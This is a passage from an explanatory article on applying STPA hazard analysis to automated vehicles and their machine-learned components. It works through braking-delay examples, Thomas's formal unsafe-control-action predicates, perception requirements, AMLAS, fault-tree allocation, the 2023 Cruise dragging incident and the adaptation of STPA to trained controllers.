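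An entry belongs in the analysis even if a safeguard already exists. A remote operator might stop a car whose AEB has not braked, but might also be looking at another screen. Engineers would want AEB to brake in either case.

The same four categories also apply to controllers outside the car. Berger analyses an autonomous machine that carries goods around an industrial site under a central traffic and mission control system. In one entry, the central system sends data about the weather and other conditions too late for the machine to adjust its driving. For a car company, a comparable entry might be failing to withdraw its cars from a district when roadworks have made their maps wrong.

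Lists of unsafe control actions can stay fairly short if analysts keep the commands general. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture (2017)* reports 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated vehicle with high-level commands such as "trajectory".

### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA (2025)* divides each of these two types of scenario into two subtypes. In practice, most scenarios for AEB involve one of four problems.

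A controller with a **faulty control algorithm** has correct information but the wrong rule for using it. Gautham and colleagues describe a speed controller that does not release the throttle when the AEB status shows braking. The car then brakes and accelerates at the same time, which strains the brakes and may lead to a collision.

A **wrong process model** can lead to a hazardous state even when the controller's rule is sound, because the controller has wrong information about the car or the road. In another of their scenarios, AEB starts braking without updating its status. The speed controller's process model therefore shows no braking, and it keeps the throttle open. When the team injected this fault into a simulated car, the gap to the object ahead fell to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres, even though the speed controller followed its rule correctly.

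**Missing or delayed feedback** is a common cause of a wrong process model. The status number may be correct when AEB sends it but reach the speed controller too late. Some designs lack the feedback entirely, as with the missing fault message to the remote operator.

A hazardous state can arise even when the controller gives the right command, because the brakes may not respond or the car may not slow down. Leveson and Thomas's examples for aircraft brakes include a wiring error, low hydraulic pressure, and wheels that skim over a wet runway. The crew may also have switched the brakes earlier to a mode that bypasses the controller. Conversely, a faulty valve can apply the brakes without any command.

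A controller can also misinterpret correct feedback. In another aircraft example from Leveson and Thomas, the anti-skid system releases and reapplies the brakes, and the measured wheel speed may briefly fall to zero. The braking controller interprets this as the aircraft having stopped, so it does not brake. During a skid, the wheel's speed is a poor guide to the aircraft's speed.

Leveson and Thomas still include physical failures of the controller or its power supply, but they warn against listing isolated causes such as "sensor failure", because this makes the exercise resemble FMEA and hides combinations of causes. Berger's worked example comes close to this, since it lists a failure in the central system, a failure in its connection to the machine, and incorrect data as the causes of two different unsafe commands. A designer would need to know which data could be wrong, and why, before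 changing anything.

In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) criticises fault trees for having no rule for when analysts should stop looking for deeper causes. Loss scenarios have much the same problem, and several of the lists of causes in the STPA Handbook end with "Etc."

### From a delayed reading to a hazardous state

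A delay can cause a collision even when every part meets its specification, as an example with illustrative figures shows. A car is approaching a stopped truck at 20 metres per second and needs 43.3 metres to stop, as in the earlier calculation. In this example, the half-second reaction time in that calculation covers only the time between the controller's command and the brakes taking hold. The designers set AEB to brake fully when the reported distance falls to 46 metres, which seems to leave a margin of 2.7 metres.

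The reported distance is slightly out of date when it arrives:

| Part | Longest delay its specification allows | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Filter that smooths the readings | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Data network | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| **Total** | **No limit set** | **0.20 s** |

In 0.20 seconds the car travels 4 metres, with these results:

1. The sensors measure a distance of 46 metres.
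2. After 0.13 seconds, the car is 43.3 metres from the truck. It is about to enter the hazardous state, but the latest distance to reach the controller is 47.3 metres, so AEB does not brake.
3. After 0.20 seconds, the 46-metre reading arrives and AEB commands full braking. The true distance is now 42 metres.
4. The car hits the truck at about 4 metres per second.

An analyst using STPA would trace this path backwards from the hazard, which is that the car is too close to the truck to stop. The unsafe control action is a brake command that comes too late, because the controller's process model puts the truck 4 metres further away than it is. The process model is wrong because its feedback is old. Three delays, each acceptable on its own, add up to make it old, and nobody has set a limit for the total.

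Gautham and colleagues describe a closely related scenario in which distance and speed readings reach AEB late, so it calculates the time to collision late. In their simulation, an attacker caused the delay by sending extra messages over the car's data network. Delays can also occur without an attacker, and Leveson and Thomas list ordinary filtering as one reason an aircraft's wheel-speed readings might arrive late.

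Testing the parts one at a time would not reveal the problem, and a test of the whole car could miss it too. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 13.3 metres to stop. With the same margin as before, AEB would brake at a reported distance of 16 metres. The true distance would be 14 metres, so the car would still stop in time.

### Thomas's formal version

The procedure so far relies on analysts to think of the right contexts. To make this more systematic, John Thomas, who later co-wrote the STPA Handbook, writes an unsafe control action as four items, (S, T, CA, C). S is the controller, T is either "provided" or "not provided", CA is the control action and C is the context. A context is a combination of variables and their values, such as "train is moving" and "emergency exists". Analysts consider timing separately, by checking whether a command that is safe in a given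 context becomes hazardous if it comes too early or too late.

He then defines two predicates, which are statements that are either true or false for a given set of items:

- **HP(H, S, CA, C)** is true if controller S causes hazard H by providing command CA in context C.
- **HNP(H, S, CA, C)** is true if controller S causes hazard H by not providing command CA in context C.

A third predicate, **R(S, CA, C)**, is the requirement. It is true if the controller must provide the command in that context. Two rules connect it to the hazards, and they apply to every hazard, controller, command and context:

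HP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ not R(S, CA, C)

HNP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ R(S, CA, C)

In words, the controller must not give a command where giving it is hazardous, and must give it where withholding it is hazardous. No requirement can satisfy both rules if giving and withholding the command are both hazardous in the same context. Thomas therefore adds a check, in which H1 and H2 may be the same hazard or different ones:

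HP(H1, S, CA, C) ⇒ not HNP(H2, S, CA, C)

As a simplified illustration, the table applies this to the full braking command, with two hazards: being too close to an obstacle ahead and being too close to a vehicle behind.

| Obstacle close ahead? | Vehicle close behind? | Hazardous to brake fully? | Hazardous not to? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No safety requirement |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Must not brake fully |
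| Yes | No | No | Yes | Must brake fully |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict |

When the road is clear in both directions, these two hazards do not determine what the car should do, so engineers can decide on other grounds. Thomas handles such cases with another predicate, which identifies commands the system must give to do its job. Train doors, for instance, must open at a platform even when nobody is in danger, so that passengers can get off. He checks these commands against the hazards in the same way.

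When a car has an obstacle ahead and a vehicle close behind, software can flag the conflict but usually cannot resolve it. Engineers might have the car begin braking earlier and more gently, which gives the driver behind more time. They could also rank the hazards and accept the lesser one. Thomas allows this in some cases but thinks the best solutions usually involve changing the design.

The table also shows a gap in the control structure. The AEB controller that Gautham and colleagues describe receives only the distance and relative speed of the most important object. If that object is ahead, the controller has no information about a vehicle behind, so it cannot distinguish the last two rows without additional feedback, whatever braking rule it uses.

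Conflicts also arise in real designs. Thomas's doctoral thesis (2013), which has the same title as the earlier paper, includes a study of a nuclear power plant. If a tube in the steam generator bursts, radioactive coolant can contaminate the steam, which is a reason to close the main steam valve. But closing it reduces cooling, which is dangerous if the other cooling and support systems are inadequate. Thomas assumed that keeping the valve open might be best in that case, and asked for experts to review that assumption.

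The check can only find conflicts that analysts have entered in the table. One row in Thomas's thesis concerns a person in the doorway of a train that has stopped out of line with the platform. His hazards include doors closing on a person and doors opening away from a platform, so both opening the doors and leaving them shut look hazardous. But he marks leaving them shut as not hazardous, assuming it is best to alert a crew member. That may well be the right decision, but the software will not report a conflict there, so reviewers have to read the footnote to find it.

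Thomas also uses these tables to speed up the search for loss scenarios. For each hazardous command, analysts can list the process-model errors that would explain it, then investigate each error once even if it explains several commands. According to Thomas's thesis, a train-door controller that wrongly registers the train as moving could cause three hazardous commands. One of the three appears to be a mistake in the thesis, since a controller that opens the doors of a moving train has presumably registered it as stopped. The other two do share this cause, so analysts can investigate it once for both.

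### Too many contexts

Each variable multiplies the number of contexts by the number of values it can take. Four variables with three values each give 81 contexts, and ten variables with two values each give 1,024. One table in Thomas's thesis has ten such two-valued variables, all sensor readings for the train doors. The door controller has four commands, and analysts have to consider both giving and withholding each one in every context, which makes 8,192 judgements before they consider timing.

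The simplest remedy is to start with broader variables. Thomas uses "emergency" for anything that requires an evacuation, so the first table does not need separate columns for fire, smoke and toxic gas. Analysts can also reduce a continuous quantity to the few values that matter, such as "stopped" and "moving" for a train's speed. But the values must cover every possibility, so "open" and "closed" are not enough for a door that can jam halfway.

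If analysts gave three values each to the car's gap, its speed, the road's grip and the current level of braking, they would have 81 contexts. A single yes-or-no variable, whether the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, captures most of what they need to know. But the car still has to work out the answer from its sensors, and an error there would produce a wrong process model.

Many rows are also redundant. In Thomas's analysis, keeping the doors shut is not hazardous if the train is moving, whatever the other three variables are, so one row can replace eight. With similar simplifications, Thomas reduces a table of 16 contexts to five rows.

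For larger tables, analysts can write rules and have software fill in the rows. In the nuclear study, closing the steam valve while the support systems are inadequate always risks overheating the reactor, and this one rule covers half of a 16-row table. The software can also report rows that no rule covers and rules that contradict each other. Thomas reports using a few rules to fill tables with hundreds of rows.

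He also generates detailed tables from simpler ones. Analysts first decide what the controller should do when the train is moving or stopped, then specify which sensor readings count as "moving". Software combines the two and simplifies the result. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake about the sensors spreads through the whole table. In one generated row, two speed sensors show that the train has stopped, a third shows that it is moving, and other sensors detect smoke and toxic gas. The table marks keeping the doors shut as not hazardous, evidently because a single "moving" reading is enough to classify the train as moving. If the third sensor is wrong, the train has stopped and the closed doors trap passengers in the smoke.

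## How do those paths change what is required of a component?

A developer who considers a car's pedestrian detector in isolation might require it to find 99.9 percent of pedestrians. A detector that found every pedestrian, but only from five metres away, would meet this requirement, and a car at ordinary speeds would still hit them. The percentage also gives someone on the pavement 60 metres away the same weight as a child in the road 30 metres ahead.

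Loss scenarios supply the missing context. In the delayed-reading example, the car hit the truck because the brake command came 4 metres too late. To block a path like that, a requirement has to state which objects the detector must report, at what distance, within what delay and in which conditions. It also has to cover what the rest of the car does when the detector misses something. For a car limited to 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it might read:

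> On a dry road in daylight, the perception system shall report any person in the car's path, whether standing, crouching or lying down, before the car is within 26.3 metres of them. If the system cannot confirm that the road is clear for that distance, the car shall slow down until it can stop within the distance the system can confirm is clear.

The 26.3 metres is the car's stopping distance at 15 m/s, calculated with the same formula as before. The second sentence applies to the software that chooses the speed, and helps when glare or spray makes the camera's output visibly unreliable. It does not help if the detector reports an empty road with high confidence, so designers also need a second source of information, such as radar, that can contradict the detector.

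### Range, speed and brakes

The stopping calculation links the detector to the rest of the car. If the detector's range is r, the speed is v, the reaction time is t and the braking rate is a, the car can stop for a stationary obstacle only if:

r ≥ vt + v² ÷ 2a

Suppose the detector reliably reports obstacles up to 35 metres away, and the car again takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². At 10 m/s the car needs 13.3 metres to stop, so the detector is more than adequate. At 20 m/s it needs 43.3 metres, so the same detector is inadequate even if it never makes a mistake within its range.

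Engineers can fix this without touching the detector. Setting r to 35 and solving for v gives a top speed of about 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). They could also change one of the other terms:

| Change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the detector's range | 35 m | 43.3 m |
| Lower the top speed | 20 m/s | 17.7 m/s |
| Brake harder | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| React faster | 0.5 s | 0.08 s |

Each change is enough on its own, but each has a drawback. Harder braking increases the danger from a vehicle close behind, and a reaction time of 0.08 seconds is probably unrealistic. Lowering the speed makes journeys longer, but it is the easiest change to check.

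On the slippery road from the earlier example, the car brakes at only 3 m/s² and needs 76.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The 35-metre detector therefore limits its speed there to 13.1 m/s (47 km/h). To apply that limit, something in the car has to recognise that the road is wet, which is a new requirement on a different component that studying the pedestrian detector's accuracy would not have revealed.

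If the sensors and data network add the 0.2-second delay from the earlier example, the car's top speed on a dry road also falls, from 17.7 to 16.7 m/s.

The Tesla crash in Florida illustrates a similar choice. According to Dobbe, designers should either make predictable situations such as a crossing truck detectable, or restrict the vision system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

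### Why misses in a row matter most

A car approaching a pedestrian takes many pictures of the same person, so failing to detect the person in one picture rarely matters. It is dangerous when the detector keeps missing that person until it is too late to stop.

Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector's range is 35 metres. The table shows the most pictures in a row that the detector can miss, starting when the person comes into range, while still leaving the car enough distance to stop. It leaves out processing delays and assumes the worst-case timing of the first picture.

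| Speed | Stopping distance | Distance travelled between pictures | Misses in a row the car can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 1.0 m | 20 |
| 15 m/s | 26.3 m | 1.5 m | 4 |
| 17 m/s | 32.6 m | 1.7 m | 0 |

At 17 m/s the car is within its speed limit only if the detector works the first time. Slowing to 15 m/s lets the car tolerate four missed detections.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s has a detector that finds the pedestrian in 99.9 percent of pictures, and five misses in a row may cause a collision. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.001⁵, or one in 10¹⁵. But suppose instead that the detector misses the same one pedestrian in a thousand in every picture, perhaps because of an unusual coat or posture. Its accuracy per picture is still 99.9 percent, but the car now fails to stop in time for one pedestrian in a thousand.

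Real detectors fall between these extremes, and even a moderate tendency to repeat mistakes brings them close to the worse one. If a miss raises the chance of missing the next picture to 90 percent, the chance of missing five in a row is 0.001 × 0.9⁴, or about one in 1,500. Repeated mistakes are likely because the clothing, lighting and background barely change in the tenth of a second between pictures.

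A better requirement would therefore limit how long the detector may lose a person within a given range. Developers can check this on recorded sequences, but not on unrelated photographs.

They also have to limit false alarms, since needless hard braking is dangerous. A common remedy is to brake only after several detections in a row. If the car at 15 m/s waits for three detections, it uses two more pictures, so it can tolerate only two misses at the start instead of four.

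### A manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car owned by the company Cruise. The driverless car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward about 6 metres with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes and released a redacted version of its analysis in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, about the last moment when braking could have prevented it. An attentive human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

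The car drove on because of its rules for what to do after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending partly on what it had hit and where on the car the impact was.

Exponent traced what happened next:

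1. The pedestrian was lying on the ground, largely hidden from the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane.
2. The collision software relied on this poor position data and registered an impact on the side of the car, when she was in fact in front of it.
3. For a side impact of this kind, the software called for the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
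4. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it set off to find a place to stop. It reached 3.4 m/s.
5. It stopped for good only after one rear wheel had turned out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The pull-over function worked as its designers intended after a side impact, moving the car to get it out of traffic, but this dragged an injured woman along the road. The example is less clear-cut than Mars Polar Lander because the system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and its map was also wrong. Still, it shows that a component can meet its own requirement and cause harm when that requirement leaves out a context.

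A better pedestrian classifier would not have prevented the dragging. The car had identified the woman correctly before the Nissan hit her, but only intermittently afterwards. When choosing what to do after a collision, however, the software treated anything other than a vehicle or other large object as a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the second movement. The error that mattered was about her position, and a target of detecting 99.9 percent of pedestrians would not have covered it.

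An STPA analyst would treat "pull over" as a command and look for contexts in which it is unsafe, such as when somebody may be under the car or directly in front of it. The resulting constraint could be that, after hitting anything other than a vehicle, the car must not move until it has confirmed that nobody is there. The collision software would then no longer need to classify the impact correctly as "front" or "side", because the car would remain stopped whenever it was unsure. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, so some of the information needed for this check was available.

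This constraint has a drawback, because a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance. It is also much easier to write after the crash than before. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this flaw could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so few developers would have encountered it on the road. The company recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary.

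### From a hazard to a trained model

In STPA, each unsafe control action becomes a constraint on the controller, and each loss scenario becomes a requirement on whichever part could prevent it. The table shows both for a brake command that comes too late.

| Why the command comes too late | Requirement | Part responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does not report a person lying down | Report people in any posture | Pedestrian detector |
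| Readings are 0.2 seconds old | Limit the total delay from sensor to controller | Sensors, filter and network together |
| The controller assumes a dry road when it is wet | Estimate grip, and assume a wet road when unsure | Road-condition software |
| A parked van hides the person | Slow down near places where someone could be hidden | Speed-planning software |

Only the first row is about how well the detector recognises people. A strength of the method is that it also identifies the other three requirements, which a team would miss if it asked only how to improve the detector. But the requirements are still in ordinary language, and a developer can't tell from "report people in any posture" which data to collect or when the model is good enough.

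At this point, engineers can use *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a procedure from the University of York. It divides the work into six stages, from defining the component's role to installing the finished model. In the first stage, engineers set a safety requirement for the component without mentioning any machine-learning technique or score. In the guidance's example, a car is 50 metres from a crossing, and its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions.

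In the second stage, engineers translate this into requirements they can measure in a model's output. For example, the model must place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position in each picture, and detect anyone in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The model must also be robust, for example to the expected range of lighting and to people in any pose. These requirements then determine the training data, which might have to include pictures taken at all times of day.

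Hawkins and colleagues want performance measures to reflect how dangerous each error is. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, but a simple accuracy score counts each as one error. Engineers can set lower requirements for the model if other equipment or a person provides backup, but they have to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

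The translation can still go wrong. The 5-pixel limit, for example, allows a much larger position error in one direction than in another if the car estimates distance from the point where a pedestrian's feet meet a flat road. With a level camera 1.4 metres above the ground, 1,920 pixels across and a 60-degree field of view, a sideways error of 5 pixels at 50 metres is only about 15 centimetres, but the same error upwards puts the pedestrian at 56 metres. That 6-metre error is harmless in some designs, but it would exceed the 2.7-metre margin in the earlier braking example. The 0.93 figure has a similar problem, since it could mean 93 percent of pictures or 93 percent of people.

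AMLAS includes a check that could catch such mistakes. Engineers can simulate a system whose model meets the written requirements exactly and see whether it behaves safely. If a simulated car with 5-pixel errors hits pedestrians, the requirement is wrong, even if the real model meets it.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole AMLAS procedure to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians on rural roads. It presents all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS calls for, along with a complete safety case for the learned component. This shows that a team can complete the process, but the system exists only in simulation, and its developers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

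AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given and records the assumption that they are correct. If nobody considered a person lying under the car when those requirements were written, AMLAS may not reveal the omission, although it does call for teams to send new findings back to the system's safety engineers. It also illustrates the link between a model's error and a hazard with a simple chain of events, the kind of accident model that Leveson criticises. In practice, AMLAS works well with STPA, which supplies the requirements that AMLAS needs at the start.

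### Starting from the car's behaviour

Nolte and colleagues consider how the vehicle should behave in traffic before they consider its technology. In their hypothetical example, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is staying in lane at a speed that leaves too little time to brake. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

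The car might behave this way because its specification never mentioned hidden areas where a pedestrian could be. The car must therefore be able to respond to road users it cannot yet see. If a learned model handles perception, its training data must contain labelled hidden areas.

This reasoning leads to a requirement that nobody would derive from a detection score, because a detector cannot find a person who is completely hidden. The label is useful only if the car also slows down. If somebody could step out 10 metres ahead, the formula gives a maximum speed of 8.4 m/s, or about 30 km/h.

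Starting from behaviour also lets engineers use one analysis for several standards, since the car is going too fast whether the cause is a broken sensor, a weak model or a gap in the specification. But Nolte and colleagues do not explain how much labelled data is enough or how often the model may overlook a hidden area. They acknowledge that researchers still lack a good way to connect safety measures for a whole vehicle with performance measures for its AI components. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, assumes engineers have already done the system-level analysis and does not provide a way to connect the two.

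### Dividing up an acceptable risk

Fault trees can provide the missing numerical limits for components. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use HAZOP to identify hazards and their causes, arrange these into chains of events, and build fault trees from the chains. Engineers then choose an acceptable probability for the unwanted event at the top of the tree and work down to a limit for each component. They might base the acceptable probability on the performance of human drivers or of an existing system.

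For a model that classifies its inputs, Dong and colleagues express the limit as the probability of misclassifying a random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, such as a camera picture. I(x) is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Op(x) describes how likely that input is in use. Unlike a score on an arbitrary test set, the formula weights errors by how often they will arise in use. Dong and colleagues also recommend counting only errors that affect safety.

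Suppose that designers will accept one missed pedestrian in 100 million encounters, and that the system misses a pedestrian only when its camera and radar both do. If the two sensors fail independently, each may miss one pedestrian in 10,000, because 0.0001 × 0.0001 is one in 100 million. This far easier target for each sensor is the main attraction of the method.

But suppose all the misses occur in heavy fog, which accounts for 1 percent of encounters. In fog each sensor misses one pedestrian in 100, so each still meets its target of one in 10,000 overall. Both sensors miss together in one encounter in a million, which is a hundred times the acceptable rate. The system fails its requirement even though each component meets its own, because the fault tree assumed that the sensors fail independently.

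The definition of λ also treats successive inputs as independent, so it handles misses that persist from one image to the next poorly. Engineers could reduce the problem by treating a whole approach to a pedestrian as one input, but would then have far fewer examples to learn from. Dong and colleagues applied their methods to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, so the approach is workable. For a car's perception system, though, it seems safer to add a limit on λ to the requirements on range and persistent misses than to replace them with it.

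### Keeping only the errors that matter

Another approach starts with the finished model and looks for mistakes that would make the whole system unsafe. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) write the system's requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. A car's requirement might be that its distance to an obstacle never reaches zero. One program searches a model of the system for runs that violate the requirement, working together with another that analyses the learned component. Dreossi and colleagues demonstrated this on an automatic emergency braking system that used deep neural networks for perception.

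Simulating the same situation twice, once with a detector that is always right and once with one that always misses, shows whether the detector's accuracy matters. If the car is safe both times, perhaps because radar triggers the brakes, the detector's mistakes do not matter. If the car crashes both times, as it would at 20 m/s with a 35-metre detection range, a more accurate detector with the same range cannot help. Searching for images that fool the detector is worthwhile only in situations where the two outcomes differ.

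This turns a long list of errors into a shorter, more useful one. For example, a developer might learn that the detector's mistakes about distant signs are harmless, but that missing a dark car against a bright sky causes a crash. The developer can then write a requirement for that case. Even if the search finds nothing, there may be dangerous errors that it did not reach or that the simulator cannot reproduce.

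| Approach | Starting point | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Hazards and unsafe commands | Requirements for any part of the system | Gives no error rates |
| AMLAS | Existing system safety requirements | Measurable requirements for a model and its data | Inherits mistakes in those requirements |
| Behaviour-level analysis | Traffic scenarios | Required behaviour, abilities and training data | Link to component scores still missing |
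| Fault-tree allocation | Acceptable risk | A maximum error rate for each part | Often relies on independent failures |
| Falsification | A formal requirement and a system model | Component errors that make the system unsafe | Cannot show that no others exist |

A team could sensibly use several of these methods in turn. It could use STPA or a behaviour-level analysis to establish what the detector has to do, AMLAS to turn that into measurements, and falsification to check whether it chose the right measurements.

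### Components rated as not safety-relevant

Some components never reach this stage because an earlier analysis has classified them as irrelevant to safety. ISO 26262 has a rating below its A-to-D scale, QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that AI components rated QM can still cause hazards. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. A learned perception system checks whether the road is suitable. If it approves an unsuitable road, drivers may let go of the wheel when they still need to steer.

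The ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. A separate analysis under ISO 21448 found that the same event could cause severe injuries, which drivers could normally, but not easily, prevent. In such cases, ISO 21448 calls for a further assessment of the remaining risk, even if the event is rated QM.

Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high without measuring it, so they have not shown that the feature is dangerous. But they do show that a QM rating is no reason to skip the analysis. The rating table they reproduce assigns QM to this combination of severity and controllability only if the situation is rare. A feature that drivers use every day on changing roads could make that situation common.

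Systems-theoretic analysis examines the command before rating the component. "Enable hands-off driving" is unsafe when the road is unsuitable, so the perception system needs a strict limit on false approvals. Wrongly refusing a suitable road is mostly an inconvenience. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between these errors. Abbaspour and colleagues likewise recommend cautious activation rules that minimize false approvals, with cross-checks between different kinds of sensor.

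### Too many requirements, and some that nobody can test

Adding context to requirements increases their number. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that STPA identifies up to a few thousand requirements for a complex system such as helicopter operations or autonomous vehicles and everything around them. It also reports a lack of ways to manage and prioritise these requirements, which is a particular problem for teams that change their product quickly.

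Engineers can avoid some of this growth. The stopping formula covers every combination of speed, grip and delay, so they do not need a separate requirement for each. Postures, types of clothing and hiding places have no such formula, so a team still has to decide which to deal with first.

These requirements also depend on assumptions about other parts. The 17.7 m/s limit assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². If worn tyres reduce this to 5 m/s², the stopping distance at that speed rises from 35 to about 40 metres, and the unchanged detector is no longer good enough. A software update that raises the top speed has the same effect. Engineers therefore have to record which assumptions each requirement relies on and review the requirement whenever one changes. A simple accuracy target would avoid this work but leave the assumptions unstated.

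No one can write a requirement for a context they haven't thought of. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A requirement tied to a specific context can deal with a known hazardous scenario, but unknown ones need broader defaults, such as staying still after a collision when the situation is unclear.

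Testing is the hardest problem for learned components. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a model to do and the explicit requirements they write. The requirement "Identify a person irrespective of their pose" is clear to a human reader, but no test can include every pose. Developers can test only a sample of poses and must then argue that the model will handle the rest.

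The same difficulty continues after the car enters service. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) discuss a driverless vehicle approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Safety engineers might want to monitor the probability that the vehicle fails to detect someone, but it cannot measure this directly because that would require a record of the people it missed. Schubert and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as the model's estimated uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed. These can be useful, but the model's estimated uncertainty may be low even when the model is wrong.

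Designers can shift some of the safety requirements to components that are easier to check. It is much easier to verify that a car never exceeds 17.7 m/s than to verify that a neural network finds every pedestrian. But that speed limit assumes a detection range of 35 metres. If the range falls to 20 metres at night, the safe speed falls to 12.8 m/s, and the car will still use the 17.7 m/s limit unless something detects the change.

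## What changes when the controller is trained, not programmed?

In most of the examples so far, a learned model detects the pedestrian and written rules decide when to brake. Developers can also train a network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. The losses and hazards stay the same, because a car too close to a truck is in danger whatever is driving it. But analysts have more difficulty finding unsafe commands and explaining them.

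### What analysts need from a controller

Standard STPA works best when a controller has separate commands, a control algorithm that people can read, and an explicit process model.

| What analysts look for | In a programmed braking controller | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate commands | "Brake fully", "release throttle" | A continuous stream of numbers |
| Control algorithm | "Brake fully at 46 metres", written in code | Up to millions of weights, set by training |
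| Process model | Named variables for distance and speed | Often no value that anyone can identify as the distance |

These differences make some of the usual questions hard to answer. The *STPA Handbook* distinguishes a control algorithm that programmers implemented wrongly from one whose specification was wrong, but a trained network has no specified algorithm to check its behaviour against. It is also hard to show that a network's process model is wrong. Mars Polar Lander's investigators could point to the stored value that meant "touchdown", but a network may have no single number that represents "the person is 30 metres away".

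However, analysts can already apply STPA to some controllers that nobody can read. Leveson and Thomas include pilots, whose decisions depend on training, procedures and experience, and call a pilot's process model a mental model. They also note that an ordinary automatic controller can have an implicit process model. A PID controller, a common type in industry, calculates its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The settings for these three terms amount to assumptions about how the process will respond, and the system may become unstable if those assumptions are wrong.

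But engineers know what each of the three settings does, and investigators can ask a surviving pilot what she thought was happening. Neither is true of a network trained only to fly or drive.

### When only the perception is learned

Standard STPA still works fairly well when a trained network only supplies information. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies the usual four steps to an Amazon warehouse robot that travels at up to 2 m/s among people. A network with 180 million parameters combines lidar and camera data, while separate software plans the route and controls the motors.

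In one of Negri's scenarios, workers wear yellow vests that do not match the network's training data. The network misses them, so the motion controller does not send a stop command. In another, the warehouse lighting gradually becomes bluer, and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 percent over three months without triggering an alarm. Negri classifies both as process-model flaws, because the robot's model of the warehouse is wrong although no part has broken. Both scenarios come from the analysis, and Amazon had not yet scheduled its first pilot, so they provide little evidence of how often such errors happen.

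Analysts can trace the missing stop command back to the network without examining its weights. Identifying what the network will fail to detect is harder. Developers know to collect pictures of people in yellow vests only if someone has thought of that case, and the analysis does not show what other clothing the network would miss.

Negri also treats the network's report about its surroundings as a control action. Leveson and Thomas would normally treat the report as information for another controller, and errors in the report as a cause of unsafe commands. Negri's choice ensures that someone examines the report, but it makes commands harder to distinguish from their causes.

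### Testing a trained drone

Reinforcement learning can train the part that chooses the commands. The network, called a policy, receives an observation and takes an action, and a reward function scores the result. Over many attempts, training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

π* = arg max E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | π ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

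The E means an average over many attempts, whereas STPA is a worst-case analysis. Suppose flying close to trees earns 2 points on every flight for the time saved, but causes a crash once in every hundred flights, which loses 100 points. The crashes subtract an average of 1 point per flight, leaving a net gain of 1 point, so training favours flying close to trees.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method for such policies. They argue that analysts cannot isolate the reasoning behind a single command, and that examining every possible state and action together quickly becomes impractical. They define losses and hazards as usual, then proceed differently:

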